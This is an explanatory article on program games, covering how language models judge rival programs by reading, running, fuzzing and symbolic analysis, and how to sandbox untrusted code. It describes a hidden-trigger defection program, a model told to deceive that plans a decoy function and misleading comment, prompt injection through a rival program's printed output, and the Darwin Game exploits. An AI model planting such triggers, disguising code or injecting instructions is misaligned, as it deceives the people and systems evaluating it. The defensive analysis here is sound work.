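# How language models can judge a rival's program by reading, running, fuzzing and symbolic analysis

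## Program games and the ways to examine a rival's program

In a program game, players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns a move, and the moves decide the payoffs. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly as a model of commitment, because a player who submits a program is bound to a rule that the other side can inspect. For a long time theorists wrote short programs by hand. Language models can now write the programs and also judge those of their opponents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write Python programs that played each other over ten rounds. After each match, a model could look at its opponent's last program before writing its own next one.

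A player in a program game has to judge the rival program, the one the other player submits. A language model can do this by reading the source, running the program, trying it on thousands of generated inputs, analyzing it symbolically, or comparing it with a strategy whose behavior it already understands. Research on program games has mostly dealt with reading. Knowledge of the other methods comes largely from software testing, where testers look for bugs or backdoors rather than defections.

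### The Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way end up with 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by cooperating. In the repeated game, players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than they would get by cooperating throughout.

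Letting players submit programs changes the one-round result. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. This allows a simple strategy, now usually called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both of which are worse than 3.

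A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves. In the ordinary one-round game, a player can switch to defection without changing the other player's move, but switching to a program that defects against CliqueBot makes CliqueBot defect too.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any payoffs the players can reach with independently chosen strategies, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to as punishment (1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Readable source code therefore makes cooperation possible but does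 not guarantee it.

CliqueBot is also brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version of it. The two versions defect against each other even if they differ by only one space and both programmers wanted cooperation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, concludes that a better program would respond to what its opponent does, not to how someone typed it. Theorists have built programs that simulate the rival, and others that search for a proof that it will cooperate. A language model can do the same job less exactly, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls models in this role "approximate interpreters".

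### One known input, or every possible history

How hard it is to judge a rival depends a great deal on whether the game has one round or many.

In the one-shot game, the only input to the rival program that matters is the exact text of the program the player is about to submit, called "own source" for short, which the player already has. If the rival is deterministic, it makes one move in response, and its behavior towards all other programs has no effect on the payoff. For example, CliqueBot defects against almost every program, but this doesn't affect the payoff of a player who submits CliqueBot. If the rival draws random numbers, the player needs a probability instead of a single move. Cooper and colleagues handle this by treating the random numbers as a further input.

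In the repeated game, the rival also receives the moves so far. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) defines a strategy as a function from every possible history to a move. The best-known strategy is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It scores 3 a round against a player who always cooperates. Against one who always defects, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

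The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a ten-round game with two possible moves per round, a deterministic rival's tenth move can depend on the other player's nine earlier moves. With the other player's source code held fixed, this gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, and the rival's own earlier moves follow from these, so they add no further cases. Including the shorter histories from earlier rounds, there are 1,023 possible inputs. In a hundred-round game, the last move alone can depend on 2⁹⁹ sequences, about 6 × 10²⁹.

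A player doesn't always need to consider all of these histories. If both programs are final and deterministic, they produce only one history, which the player can find by running the match once. The other histories matter while a player is still deciding what to submit, or when either program makes random choices. They also matter if the player expects to revise a program and meet similar code again, as the models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments did.

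### A Tit for Tat program with a trigger

A trigger is an input condition that makes a program depart from its usual behavior. The program below plays Tit for Tat until the other player's last *k* moves match a stored pattern, then defects on every later move.

```python
PATTERN = "DCCDDCDC"          # the stored pattern, here k = 8 moves

def trigger_program(other_source, own_moves, other_moves):
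    # moves so far, oldest first, as strings such as "CCDC"
    if PATTERN in other_moves:
        return "D"            # the pattern has occurred: defect for good
    if other_moves == "":
        return "C"            # first round: cooperate
    return other_moves[-1]    # otherwise copy the last move
```

`in` searches the whole history, so the test succeeds in every round after the pattern first occurs. Without that test and the line below it, the program would be plain Tit for Tat. Like any program in such a game, it receives the other player's source, but it doesn't use it.

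The trigger program cooperates forever against a player who always cooperates, against Tit for Tat, and against a copy of itself. The pattern ends in C, so Tit for Tat would cooperate in the round after a match, but the trigger program defects. A player who keeps cooperating then gets 0 a round instead of 3.

In the ten-round game, only 4 of the 512 possible sequences of nine moves (1 in 128) contain the pattern. In a longer game, a player who moves at random has a 1 in 256 chance of completing the pattern on any given move from the eighth on. Each further move in the pattern halves that chance and adds one character to the program. The chance is about one in a million for a pattern of *k* = 20 moves and about one in a trillion for *k* = 40.

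The example also shows that checking whether a rival ever defects is too crude a test for repeated games. Tit for Tat is designed to defect whenever the other player has just defected. A better test is whether the rival ever defects right after the other player cooperated, which Tit for Tat never does. From here on, saying that a repeated-game rival "defects" on an input means that it defects right after the other player cooperated.

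### What each check can answer

When a language model reads a program, it judges the program from its source text without running it. The model can try to answer any question about the program, including the hardest, whether it ever defects on any input, but the answer is a judgment that may be wrong. The trigger above is easy to see in the source, but an author could hide it by computing the same pattern through a page of arithmetic.

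Execution means running the rival on a chosen input and recording what it does. If the program is deterministic, one run establishes what it does on that input, but not what it does on any other. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) notes that, for software in general, a concrete run explores a single path through the code. Execution is called simulation when a player, or a player's program, runs the rival to learn its move before choosing a reply.

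Fuzzing is the low-effort way to search for an input on which a rival's program defects. A fuzzer runs the program on many automatically generated inputs, often steering towards inputs that reach code not yet reached. Testers measure progress by coverage, the share of the program's lines, branches or paths that the tests have run. One defection proves that such an input exists, but a million runs without a defection do not prove that none exists.

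Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols for its inputs instead of specific values. At each branch, the analysis follows both sides and records what must be true of the input on each. Together, the constraints recorded along one route form its path condition, the formula an input must satisfy for execution to follow that route. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies the formula or shows that none exists. For the trigger program, one path condition requires eight consecutive moves to be D, C, C, D, D, C, D and C. The solver can work out this history directly from the condition, whereas a fuzzer would have to find it by chance.

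Baldoni and colleagues motivate symbolic analysis with a backdoor that opens only for very specific inputs, much like a trigger program in a game. An exhaustive symbolic analysis can also show whether a program never defects, because it accounts for every path. However, Bailey and Nicholas (2025) note in *Symbolic Execution in Practice* that each condition on an unknown can double the number of paths, so *n* conditions give up to 2ⁿ. They describe fuzzing as fast but often limited in coverage and symbolic execution as deeper but much slower, and recommend using symbolic execution when fuzzing gets stuck. All of this work concerns ordinary software, where programs are far longer than most game strategies.

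A player can also compare the rival with a known strategy such as Tit for Tat. Differential testing runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for a difference in output. A single difference shows that the rival is not Tit for Tat, though the rival may still be harmless. Equivalence is the much stronger claim that the two programs give the same output on every possible input. A player who establishes this can apply everything known about Tit for Tat to the rival, including whether any input makes it defect. CliqueBot's comparison of program texts is a cruder check for equivalence, because deterministic programs with identical text always behave identically, but those with different text may or may not.

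### Why no procedure settles every case

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved a theorem that limits all of these checks. If a property depends on what a program computes rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Never defecting, whatever the input, is one such property.

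This arises, for example, in a repeated game with no fixed end. For any program *A*, one can write a rival that in round *n* runs *A* for *n* steps, defects if *A* has finished by then, and otherwise cooperates. This rival always returns a move, and it defects in some round exactly when *A* eventually finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any given rival ever defects could therefore determine whether any given program ever halts, which is the halting problem and has no general solution. The limit remains even if we consider only programs that always return a move, since Rice proved it for functions that return a value on every input.

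The theorem concerns procedures that must work for every program. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and in a bounded game such methods work for many programs. In a ten-round game, the rival just described runs *A* for at most ten steps, so one can run it and watch what happens. A fixed number of rounds makes the list of histories finite, and a limit on computing steps guarantees that each run ends. With both limits, if the rival is deterministic and the player's own source code is fixed, running the rival on all 1,023 inputs of the ten-round game answers the question completely.

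Theorists have met the second condition in different ways. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always halt. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, let players submit any program but multiplied the payoff by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of computation, and gave a program that never halts a payoff of zero.

Finding the best reply to a strategy can be hard even when the strategy's running time is limited. Chen and colleagues, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constructed a strategy that treats the other player's first *n* moves as true-or-false values for the *n* variables of a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the strategy cooperates from then on; if not, it defects. A player therefore has to solve the formula to find the best reply. The general problem of finding the best payoff against a time-limited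 strategy is NP-complete, which means that a player can check a proposed reply quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Like the trigger program, this strategy responds to a secret sequence of moves, but the sequence starts cooperation instead of ending it. The trigger program's sequence is written in its first line, whereas the sequence that satisfies a formula can stay hidden from someone who has the entire source.

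When a game has infinitely many rounds, a program may be unable to find a best reply even with unlimited computing time. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, showed that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma some strategies that a program can play have no best reply that a program can play. But these are worst cases that someone has to construct carefully, and a solver can easily handle eight moves written in plain text.

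## What a language model learns from reading the source

Before language models, programs that tried to analyze their opponents' code mostly failed. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three entrants ignored it and played at random. A language model can do better because it can read an unfamiliar program and predict its behavior. The accuracy of these predictions is the baseline for every other check. Running, fuzzing or symbolically analyzing a program is worthwhile only if it catches something that reading misses.

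### The SPARC benchmark

The most direct test of what a language model learns from reading source code is SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built alongside their tournaments. It contains 239 strategies from Axelrod, an open-source Python library for research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies are 23 to 278 lines long, averaging 76, and 85 use random numbers. People wrote them for ordinary repeated games, where players do not see each other's code, so SPARC does not test how well a model understands programs that read their opponent's code.

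The model reads a strategy's source code and answers yes or no to whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The researchers determined the correct answers by running each strategy against such a player for ten rounds and labeling it cooperative only if it cooperated every time.

A class named after Tit for Tat can reveal the program's strategy by its name alone, so the researchers also prepared two altered versions of each program. The masked version removes comments and documentation and replaces class names with generic labels. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. Both versions keep the original logic. The table gives the accuracy of five of the twelve models.

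| Model | Prompt | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | Answer directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | Reason first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Answer directly | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reason first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Answer directly | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reason first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
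| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasons by default | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | Reasons by default | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering made the largest difference. Mistral Small got less than half the answers right when it answered directly, but about four in five when it reasoned first. This is probably because the question requires tracing ten rounds through the code, which a model can't do in a one-word answer.

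Names mattered much less. The best model, o4-mini, did as well on masked code as on the original and lost about four points on obfuscated code. With almost no loss of accuracy, a player can delete a rival's comments and replace its class names before giving the code to a model. This removes the easiest place for an author to plant a false description. But SPARC has no programs written to fool the reader, so it doesn't test misleading names, which add false information rather than just removing useful information.

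Even o4-mini misjudged about 29 of the 239 masked programs, an accuracy of about 88%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become far better at working with code, so that figure is best treated as a floor for what a leading model can do on this task in late 2026.

### What the score leaves out

SPARC's labels come from running the strategies. For the 154 deterministic strategies, running a short Python function ten times always gives the correct answer, while o4-mini was wrong about one time in eight across the whole benchmark. The score is still useful as a measure of how well a model reads code, which a player needs to do when running the rival's program is unsafe or there are too many inputs to test.

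The labels are less reliable for the 85 strategies that use randomness. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe running each program against the cooperator and mention no repeated runs. A strategy that defects with a 5% chance in every round has about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599), so its label depends on luck. A reader who understood the program perfectly would answer yes and still be wrong in about 40% of such cases. The models were significantly less accurate on random strategies than on deterministic ones, and some of that gap may come from noise in the labels. It is hard to tell how much, because some random strategies never defect against a cooperator. Generous Tit for Tat, for example, uses randomness only to decide whether to forgive a defection.

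A more serious limitation for judging a rival is that the question covers so little of the rival's behavior. A ten-round match against a constant cooperator passes through only ten of the 1,023 possible histories, and those ten contain only Cs. So always cooperating, Tit for Tat, and a strategy that never forgives a single defection all get the same label.

The trigger program also cooperates for all ten rounds against a constant cooperator, which never plays the Ds in the trigger pattern. The same is true for any pattern with at least one D. A pattern made only of Cs would trigger the defection within the ten rounds if it had nine moves or fewer, but not if it were longer. A model that answered "yes" for the trigger program would therefore score a point whether or not it had found the trigger, so SPARC accuracy doesn't measure how often models detect hidden defections.

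### Reading in tournaments between programs

In the rest of their paper, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report results from program games proper. They had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both sides of a series of ten matches, and repeated each series ten times. They told some copies of the model only to maximize their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive the opponent when it helped. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid and a player loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's color.

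The model reads the rival's previous program between matches, and the program it writes can inspect the rival's current source during play. The researchers measured this inspection by tracing how each program used the input holding the rival's source, including in assignments, function calls and conditions. In both games, inspection was highest in the first match and then fell sharply, and later programs relied mostly on the history of play. The models still responded to their opponents, since GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the programs from later matches as developed independently of the opponent's previous one.

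One plausible reason is that the model has no earlier program to read before the first match, so any reading has to happen inside the program it writes. After that, the model can do the reading itself, far better than a few lines of Python can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time as the model settled on variants of Tit for Tat. This makes a rival easier to judge in a late match. If the rival never uses the source it receives, its behavior depends only on the history, and tracing the source input through the code will show whether the rival uses it.

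Programs that inspect source code tend to do it crudely. In a side experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that cooperated with similar-looking opponents. The prompt suggested heuristics such as counting the words for cooperation and defection, or distrusting very long code. These programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves in twenty-round matches, and in 305 of 306 cases they cooperated again after a round of mutual cooperation. But both players had the same instructions, and a hostile author could defeat a word count by adding a few unused strings.

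The deceptive copies of Kimi-K2 did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which higher-scoring types spread. The plain score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game, but cooperative and deceptive types could both persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player therefore has some reason to expect rival programs written to mislead.

Models don't always look at a rival's code when they can. *CodeClash* (2025) reports that in a variant of the programming game Core War, GPT-5 opened its opponent's code in 12.8% of rounds and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 99.3%. Frequent inspection brought no clear advantage there.

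### Source code or a description of it

A model can respond to the rival's source directly, or it can first describe the source in writing and respond to the description. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches in repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match. The model writing the programs receives their source, but the programs never receive each other's, so this is not a program game. At each of 20 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro received either the code of the strongest mix of programs found so far or a language model's summary of that code, and wrote a program to beat the mix. The researchers then played the final mix against 43 bots, mostly from past competitions, and scored it by its average winnings minus its loss to the bot that beat it worst.

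Their main comparison gives 122.1 for source code and 67.7 for descriptions. But the model saw only the five programs with the most weight in the mix when it was given source code, and all of them when it was given descriptions. The long version of the paper has results that separate the effect of the format from the effect of how many programs the model saw. In the table, "refinement" means that the researchers ran each new program against the mix and had the model revise it if it lost.

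| Programs shown | Refinement | Source code | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the mix | No | −54.3 ± 118.7 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
| Top five | No | 30.9 ± 51.0 | 55.8 ± 40.0 |
| Those above a minimum weight | No | 7.4 ± 45.0 | 46.9 ± 48.9 |
| All in the mix | Yes | 84.5 ± 26.1 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |
| Top five | Yes | 122.1 ± 9.8 | −44.3 ± 105.7 |
| Those above a minimum weight | Yes | −125.8 ± 101.6 | −26.4 ± 54.2 |

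Without refinement, descriptions have the higher average in all three rows. With refinement, source code has the higher average in two of the three, though its lead is small compared with the uncertainty when the model sees every program. Hennes and colleagues suggest that a large amount of source code is hard to process in a single pass, and that its benefit depends on refinement. Refinement means running programs and reporting the results, so source code seems to help mainly when the model can also test its ideas.

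The difference between the two formats is small compared with the effect of having no information about opponents, which left a model with a score of −478.9. The descriptions also came from a language model that had read the source, so both columns depend on reading. The formats differ in whether the model reads and responds in one go or writes down its understanding first. With no chance to test, writing it down first looks like the safer choice, although these scores measure success against 43 other bots, not how accurately the model understood the programs.

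Newer experiments also suggest that knowing the opponent's strategy helps. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), language models played randomly generated betting games against fixed programs that other models had written. Disclosing the program's strategy raised the models' results by about 0.7 chips per game. For comparison, the best and worst of the twelve models in the main tournament were about three chips per game apart.

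A player in a program game starts with its rival's source code, and watching the rival play is a poor substitute. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) asked models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs without any source, by observing matches and designing opponents to probe them. Each model started from a simple default program and was scored on how much it reduced the difference between that program's actions and the hidden program's. The best model removed 72% of the difference on average and the weakest 34%. Even the most successful setup removed almost all of it for only 7 of the 75 programs.

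A language model reading the source can also handle rewording, whereas CliqueBot fails when a program is reworded. In Glass's experiments, the strategies are plain-language documents, and a language model reads both players' documents to decide whether one shares money with the other. Glass notes that a model that tolerates paraphrase can also misread a strategy, such as by taking a cooperative one for an exploitative one. With Glass's payoffs, receiving one more share makes up for giving about five, so a player loses far more by being misread than by misreading someone else. An author who wants cooperation therefore has good reason to write a program that is easy to read.

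### Turning a reading into claims that a test can refute

A verdict such as "this program looks cooperative" is little use for the next check because hardly any single result would contradict it. "This program defects only after the other player has defected" is much more useful because one run can disprove it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reproduce a reading that comes close to this standard. In one Coin Game series, a copy of Kimi-K2 with instructions to deceive wrote that its opponent's program was deterministic, ignored the history, and went for the blue coin only when it was at least two steps closer than the red one. Each of these claims predicts specific moves. The model then planned a program that would exploit the rule by looking one move ahead, disguised with a decoy function and a comment calling it a slightly improved greedy heuristic. The finished program contained neither disguise,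 but the plan shows why a reading should describe what the code does and disregard its author's description.

For a rival in a program game, a useful reading covers the conditions on which the program branches, the modules it imports, any use of the clock or random numbers, any calls that run other code, and any suspected triggers. Applied to the trigger program, it might look like this:

| Item | Claim about the trigger program | Result that would refute it |
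|---|---|---|
| Branch conditions | It defects only if the pattern has occurred or the other player has just defected | A defection on a history without the pattern that is empty or ends in C |
| Imports | It needs no modules | An attempt to load a module during a run |
| Time and randomness | The same inputs always give the same move | Two different moves on identical inputs |
| Calls that run other code | It never runs or otherwise uses the other player's source | A different move when only `other_source` changes |
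| Suspected trigger | It defects after DCCDDCDC, although the last move is C | Cooperation on that history |

One run on DCCDDCDC settles the last claim. Passing runs can support the first claim but not prove it, because it covers every history without the pattern.

Testing a model's claims also doesn't check for anything the model left out, and omissions are the most dangerous mistakes in a reading. It helps to have an ordinary parser list every branch, import and function call before the model starts, and then require the model to account for each one. The parser won't skip a line, but it can miss code that the program assembles from strings and runs with Python's `exec` or `eval`, so the list should flag any call to either function as unresolved.

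A model can sometimes find a condition in the source without being able to work out when it holds. If an author hides the pattern that triggers defection in a page of arithmetic, for example, the model might see that a match leads to permanent defection but not which moves produce a match. It should then record the condition, the line where it occurs and what follows if it holds, and leave open which history of moves, if any, makes it true.

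## Running an untrusted program safely

A player has to run a rival's program to test a claim about it, which is risky because the program's author may want the player to lose. The player can run it before submitting anything, or submit a program that runs it during the match. The tournament organizer has to run every entry. Both the player and the organizer need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can access and how much of the machine's resources it can use. The best-documented example of what happens without one is a 2020 tournament between human-written programs. Most evidence about sandboxes comes from software for AI agents, which often run unreviewed code.

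### What can go wrong

The easiest way to run a rival's program is to load its function and call it:

```python
move = rival(own_source, own_moves, other_moves)
```

In Python, this line gives the rival the same powers as the program that calls it. The two programs share one process and its memory, so the rival can alter the caller's variables and functions, including the function that chooses the caller's next move. If the caller is the tournament engine, the rival can alter the scores. The rival can also do whatever the caller's user account allows, such as deleting files or sending the player's unsubmitted programs over the network.

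A rival program can also do harm by never finishing. A call to a program in an endless loop doesn't return, so the caller can't make its move. This can happen by accident when two programs simulate each other, because each waits for the other's answer. A program that keeps allocating memory or starting copies of itself can bring down the machine and every other match on it.

A language model that examines the rival's program is also exposed to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data take over the model that reads the data, because it usually reads whatever the program prints. The program could print "All histories tested, no defections found", or produce an error message telling the model to submit a program that always cooperates. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, warn that prompt injection is most dangerous when one model has private data, untrusted content and a way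 to communicate with the outside. A model playing a program game can easily have all three, since it knows its own plans, reads the rival's output and submits a program that the rival will see.

### The Darwin Game

In October 2020, lsusr, a user of the forum LessWrong, announced *The Darwin Game*, a tournament that drew 54 programs. On each turn, two programs chose whole numbers from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Two programs could share the points equally by taking turns to play 2 and 3. Each program started with 100 copies in a pool, and its share of the points in one round set its share of the pool in the next.

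Programs could read their opponent's source and run it, but under the rule "simulate at your own risk". A program could attack an opponent that was simulating it, though not the game engine, and lsusr would disqualify any program that an attack disabled. Each entry first had to play a few simple programs that ran no simulations, and any entry that hung at this stage was eliminated before it could hang other entries.

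Programs also had to be fast. The only pace lsusr guaranteed to accept was 100 moves in 0.05 seconds. lsusr calculated that a tournament of ten programs could take more than four years at 5 seconds a move. A player called Taleuntum gave up on a simulator because it could not meet the speed limit.

AbstractSpyTreeBot, by Zack_M_Davis, simulated its opponents by creating a copy of each one inside its own process and running the copy to get a move. A player called Measure, who had seen this code, wrote MeasureBot to exploit it. When another program ran MeasureBot, MeasureBot found that program and replaced its move method with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot could then play 5 and take all the points. In a post on the opening rounds of *The Darwin Game*, lsusr describes this as the only malware that anyone executed.

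The tournament had to be run three times to get the final results. In the first run, which lsusr later renamed *The Mutant Game*, engine errors gave programs their own last move instead of their opponent's and always gave the round number as 0. The second run left out AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake. The concluding post of *The Darwin Game* gives the official results, in which MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, lost the lead between rounds 21 and 40, and died out in round 436. AbstractSpyTreeBot was gone after round 26. EarlyBirdMimicBot, by a player called Multicore, won and was the only program left after round 1,208. MeasureBot's attack worked, but its one target accounted for only about 2% of MeasureBot's matches at the start.

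Fear of such attacks probably mattered more than the attack itself. Multicore's program could simulate the opponent's replies to every sequence of 2s and 3s over its next few turns and pick the best sequence, but it did so only if the opponent's source had at most two opening parentheses. Every entry needed two to define its required methods, which left none for calling other functions. Only two programs passed this test, and Multicore had asked friends to submit both to feed points to the simulator. One harmless program failed because its class definition had an optional pair of parentheses. Taleuntum falsely told some other players that a program for crashing simulators was already in the tournament. One of them later wrote that they might have submitted a simulator if they had not believed this.

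RaterBot avoided the risk by never running its opponents. According to a later post in *The Darwin Game*, it counted the 2s and 3s in the opponent's source, and the statements that returned them, to estimate how aggressive the opponent was. This method is safe but, like any word count, easy to fool.

Another group of players relied on reading source code for a harder task, recognizing each other's programs. Their programs, the CloneBots, shared a template and cooperated with any program that contained it. Each member could add their own code, but it was supposed to run only from round 90. A CloneBot checked an opponent by splitting the opponent's source into lines with Python's `splitlines()` function and comparing them with the template.

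The check was weak because `splitlines()` treats certain characters as line breaks when Python's parser does not. Multicore, who had joined the group, put one of these characters in a comment. The check then found the expected lines of template code, but Python treated them all as one long comment and skipped them. EarlyBirdMimicBot therefore got the CloneBots' cooperation while playing its own strategy from the start. Multicore took more than eight hours to find this gap. The CloneBots could have closed it by parsing both programs with the version of Python that would run them and comparing the results, because the template code would have been missing from Multicore's parsed program.

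### Ways to contain a program

The table lists the main defenses, roughly from weakest to strongest. The times in milliseconds are from Wang and Zheng, who timed Docker, the best-known container software, and their own process sandbox, but not gVisor or Firecracker.

| Defense | What it isolates | Start-up time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the source text | Nothing, it only rejects programs | Almost none | Anything the filter doesn't recognize |
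| Restricted interpreter | Language features such as file access | Almost none | The caller's memory, if a restriction fails |
| Separate process with limits | The caller's memory and, with extra rules, files and the network | About 6 ms | Flaws in the operating system's kernel |
| Container (Docker) | Files, network and other processes | About 300 ms | Flaws in the kernel it shares with the host |
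| System-call filter (gVisor) | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | About 200 ms | Flaws in gVisor itself |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | A whole kernel for each program | About 100 ms | Flaws in the virtual machine software |
| WebAssembly | Everything the host doesn't hand over | Depends on what it has to load | Flaws in the WebAssembly engine |
| Purpose-built virtual machine | Everything outside the game's own instructions | Almost none | Flaws in the machine, and programs in other languages |

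The Darwin Game's players disagreed about how well filtering programs by their text could work. Multicore thought a filter would be of little use against disguised code. Another player replied that disguises are easy to spot, because a simple bot doesn't need imports or perhaps even strings. MeasureBot gave some support to Multicore's view, since it assembled one telltale name from single letters to get past a text search. Strict filters also reject harmless programs. In a game where the moves are "C" and "D", a ban on strings would exclude plain Tit for Tat. A filter is most useful for deciding which programs not to run.

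**A restricted interpreter.** Writing a small interpreter that can carry out only a short list of operations is safer than removing dangerous features from Python, because it is hard to be sure that none remain within reach. The trigger program only needs to search a string, make comparisons, take the last character and return a value. If the interpreter has no operation for opening a file, the program can't open one. Python's "virtual environments" are no substitute. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes that they keep packages separate but don't protect files elsewhere and can't undo a failed installation.

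**A separate process with limits.** The operating system keeps each process's memory separate, which would have stopped MeasureBot's attack. The Python code below, for Linux, starts a new process for each question. `wrapper` is a short script that reads the history, calls the rival and prints its move.

```python
import resource, subprocess, sys, tempfile

def set_limits():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (1, 1))          # 1 second of computing
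    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (2**28, 2**28))   # 256 MB of memory
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, (1024, 1024))  # 1 KB of output

def ask_rival(wrapper, history):                             # history as bytes
    with tempfile.TemporaryFile() as out:
        try:
            subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-I", wrapper], input=history,
                           stdout=out, stderr=subprocess.DEVNULL,
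                           timeout=2, preexec_fn=set_limits)
        except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
            return "timeout"
        out.seek(0)
        return {b"C": "C", b"D": "D"}.get(out.read(2).strip(), "invalid")
```

The separate two-second limit on elapsed time catches a program that sleeps instead of computing. This code still lets the rival's program read the user's files and use the network. Wang and Zheng's sandbox blocks both with Linux features that need no administrator rights. They ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or start too many processes, and each gave the result the rules required. But they warn that a hostile program might use up memory in ways their sandbox doesn't count, and they recommend running hostile code in a small virtual machine when several users share the computer.

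Start-up time matters when a player wants to test a program on many histories. Starting a new sandbox for each of the 1,023 histories of a ten-round game would take about 6 seconds at 6 ms each, or about 5 minutes with Docker at 300 ms each. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can also load a program once and then make a confined copy for each history. It made 1,000 copies in about 530 ms, so testing a simple strategy on all 1,023 histories would take a little over half a second, plus the strategy's own running time.

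Containers, gVisor and Firecracker differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use its services through system calls. Containers each have their own view of the files and network but share the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects them all. gVisor acts as a substitute kernel and handles system calls itself, which makes programs slower. Firecracker runs each program in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

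*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code, all on the same computer, using 28 probes to see how much a program could learn about the host. The container product revealed 10 details, including the processor model and the disks' serial numbers. gVisor revealed 2, and the three products based on small virtual machines revealed 0, 0 and 1. In a program game, a rival can use such details to recognize the test machine and behave differently there.

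A stronger design is not always safer in practice. Two of the three virtual machine products had not updated their engine for more than a year, so they lacked fixes for serious flaws. The container product installed an up-to-date engine by default, but it ran in a mode that switched off several standard protections. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking because different users care about different risks.

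The start-up times in the table also apply only when everything a program needs is already on the machine. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container with three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to download and become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of a sandbox's memory) with one package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Most game strategies need no large packages, so an organizer can avoid this delay by allowing only a short list of imports. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* reports that a full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds to start. That delay makes it a poor choice for running thousands of short matches.

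**WebAssembly.** WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to. A WebAssembly program can reach only its own memory and the functions the host gives it, so it can't use files or the network unless the host allows it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes WebAssembly engines as deterministic and memory-safe. To run a Python strategy this way, the organizer must load a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, which adds to start-up time.

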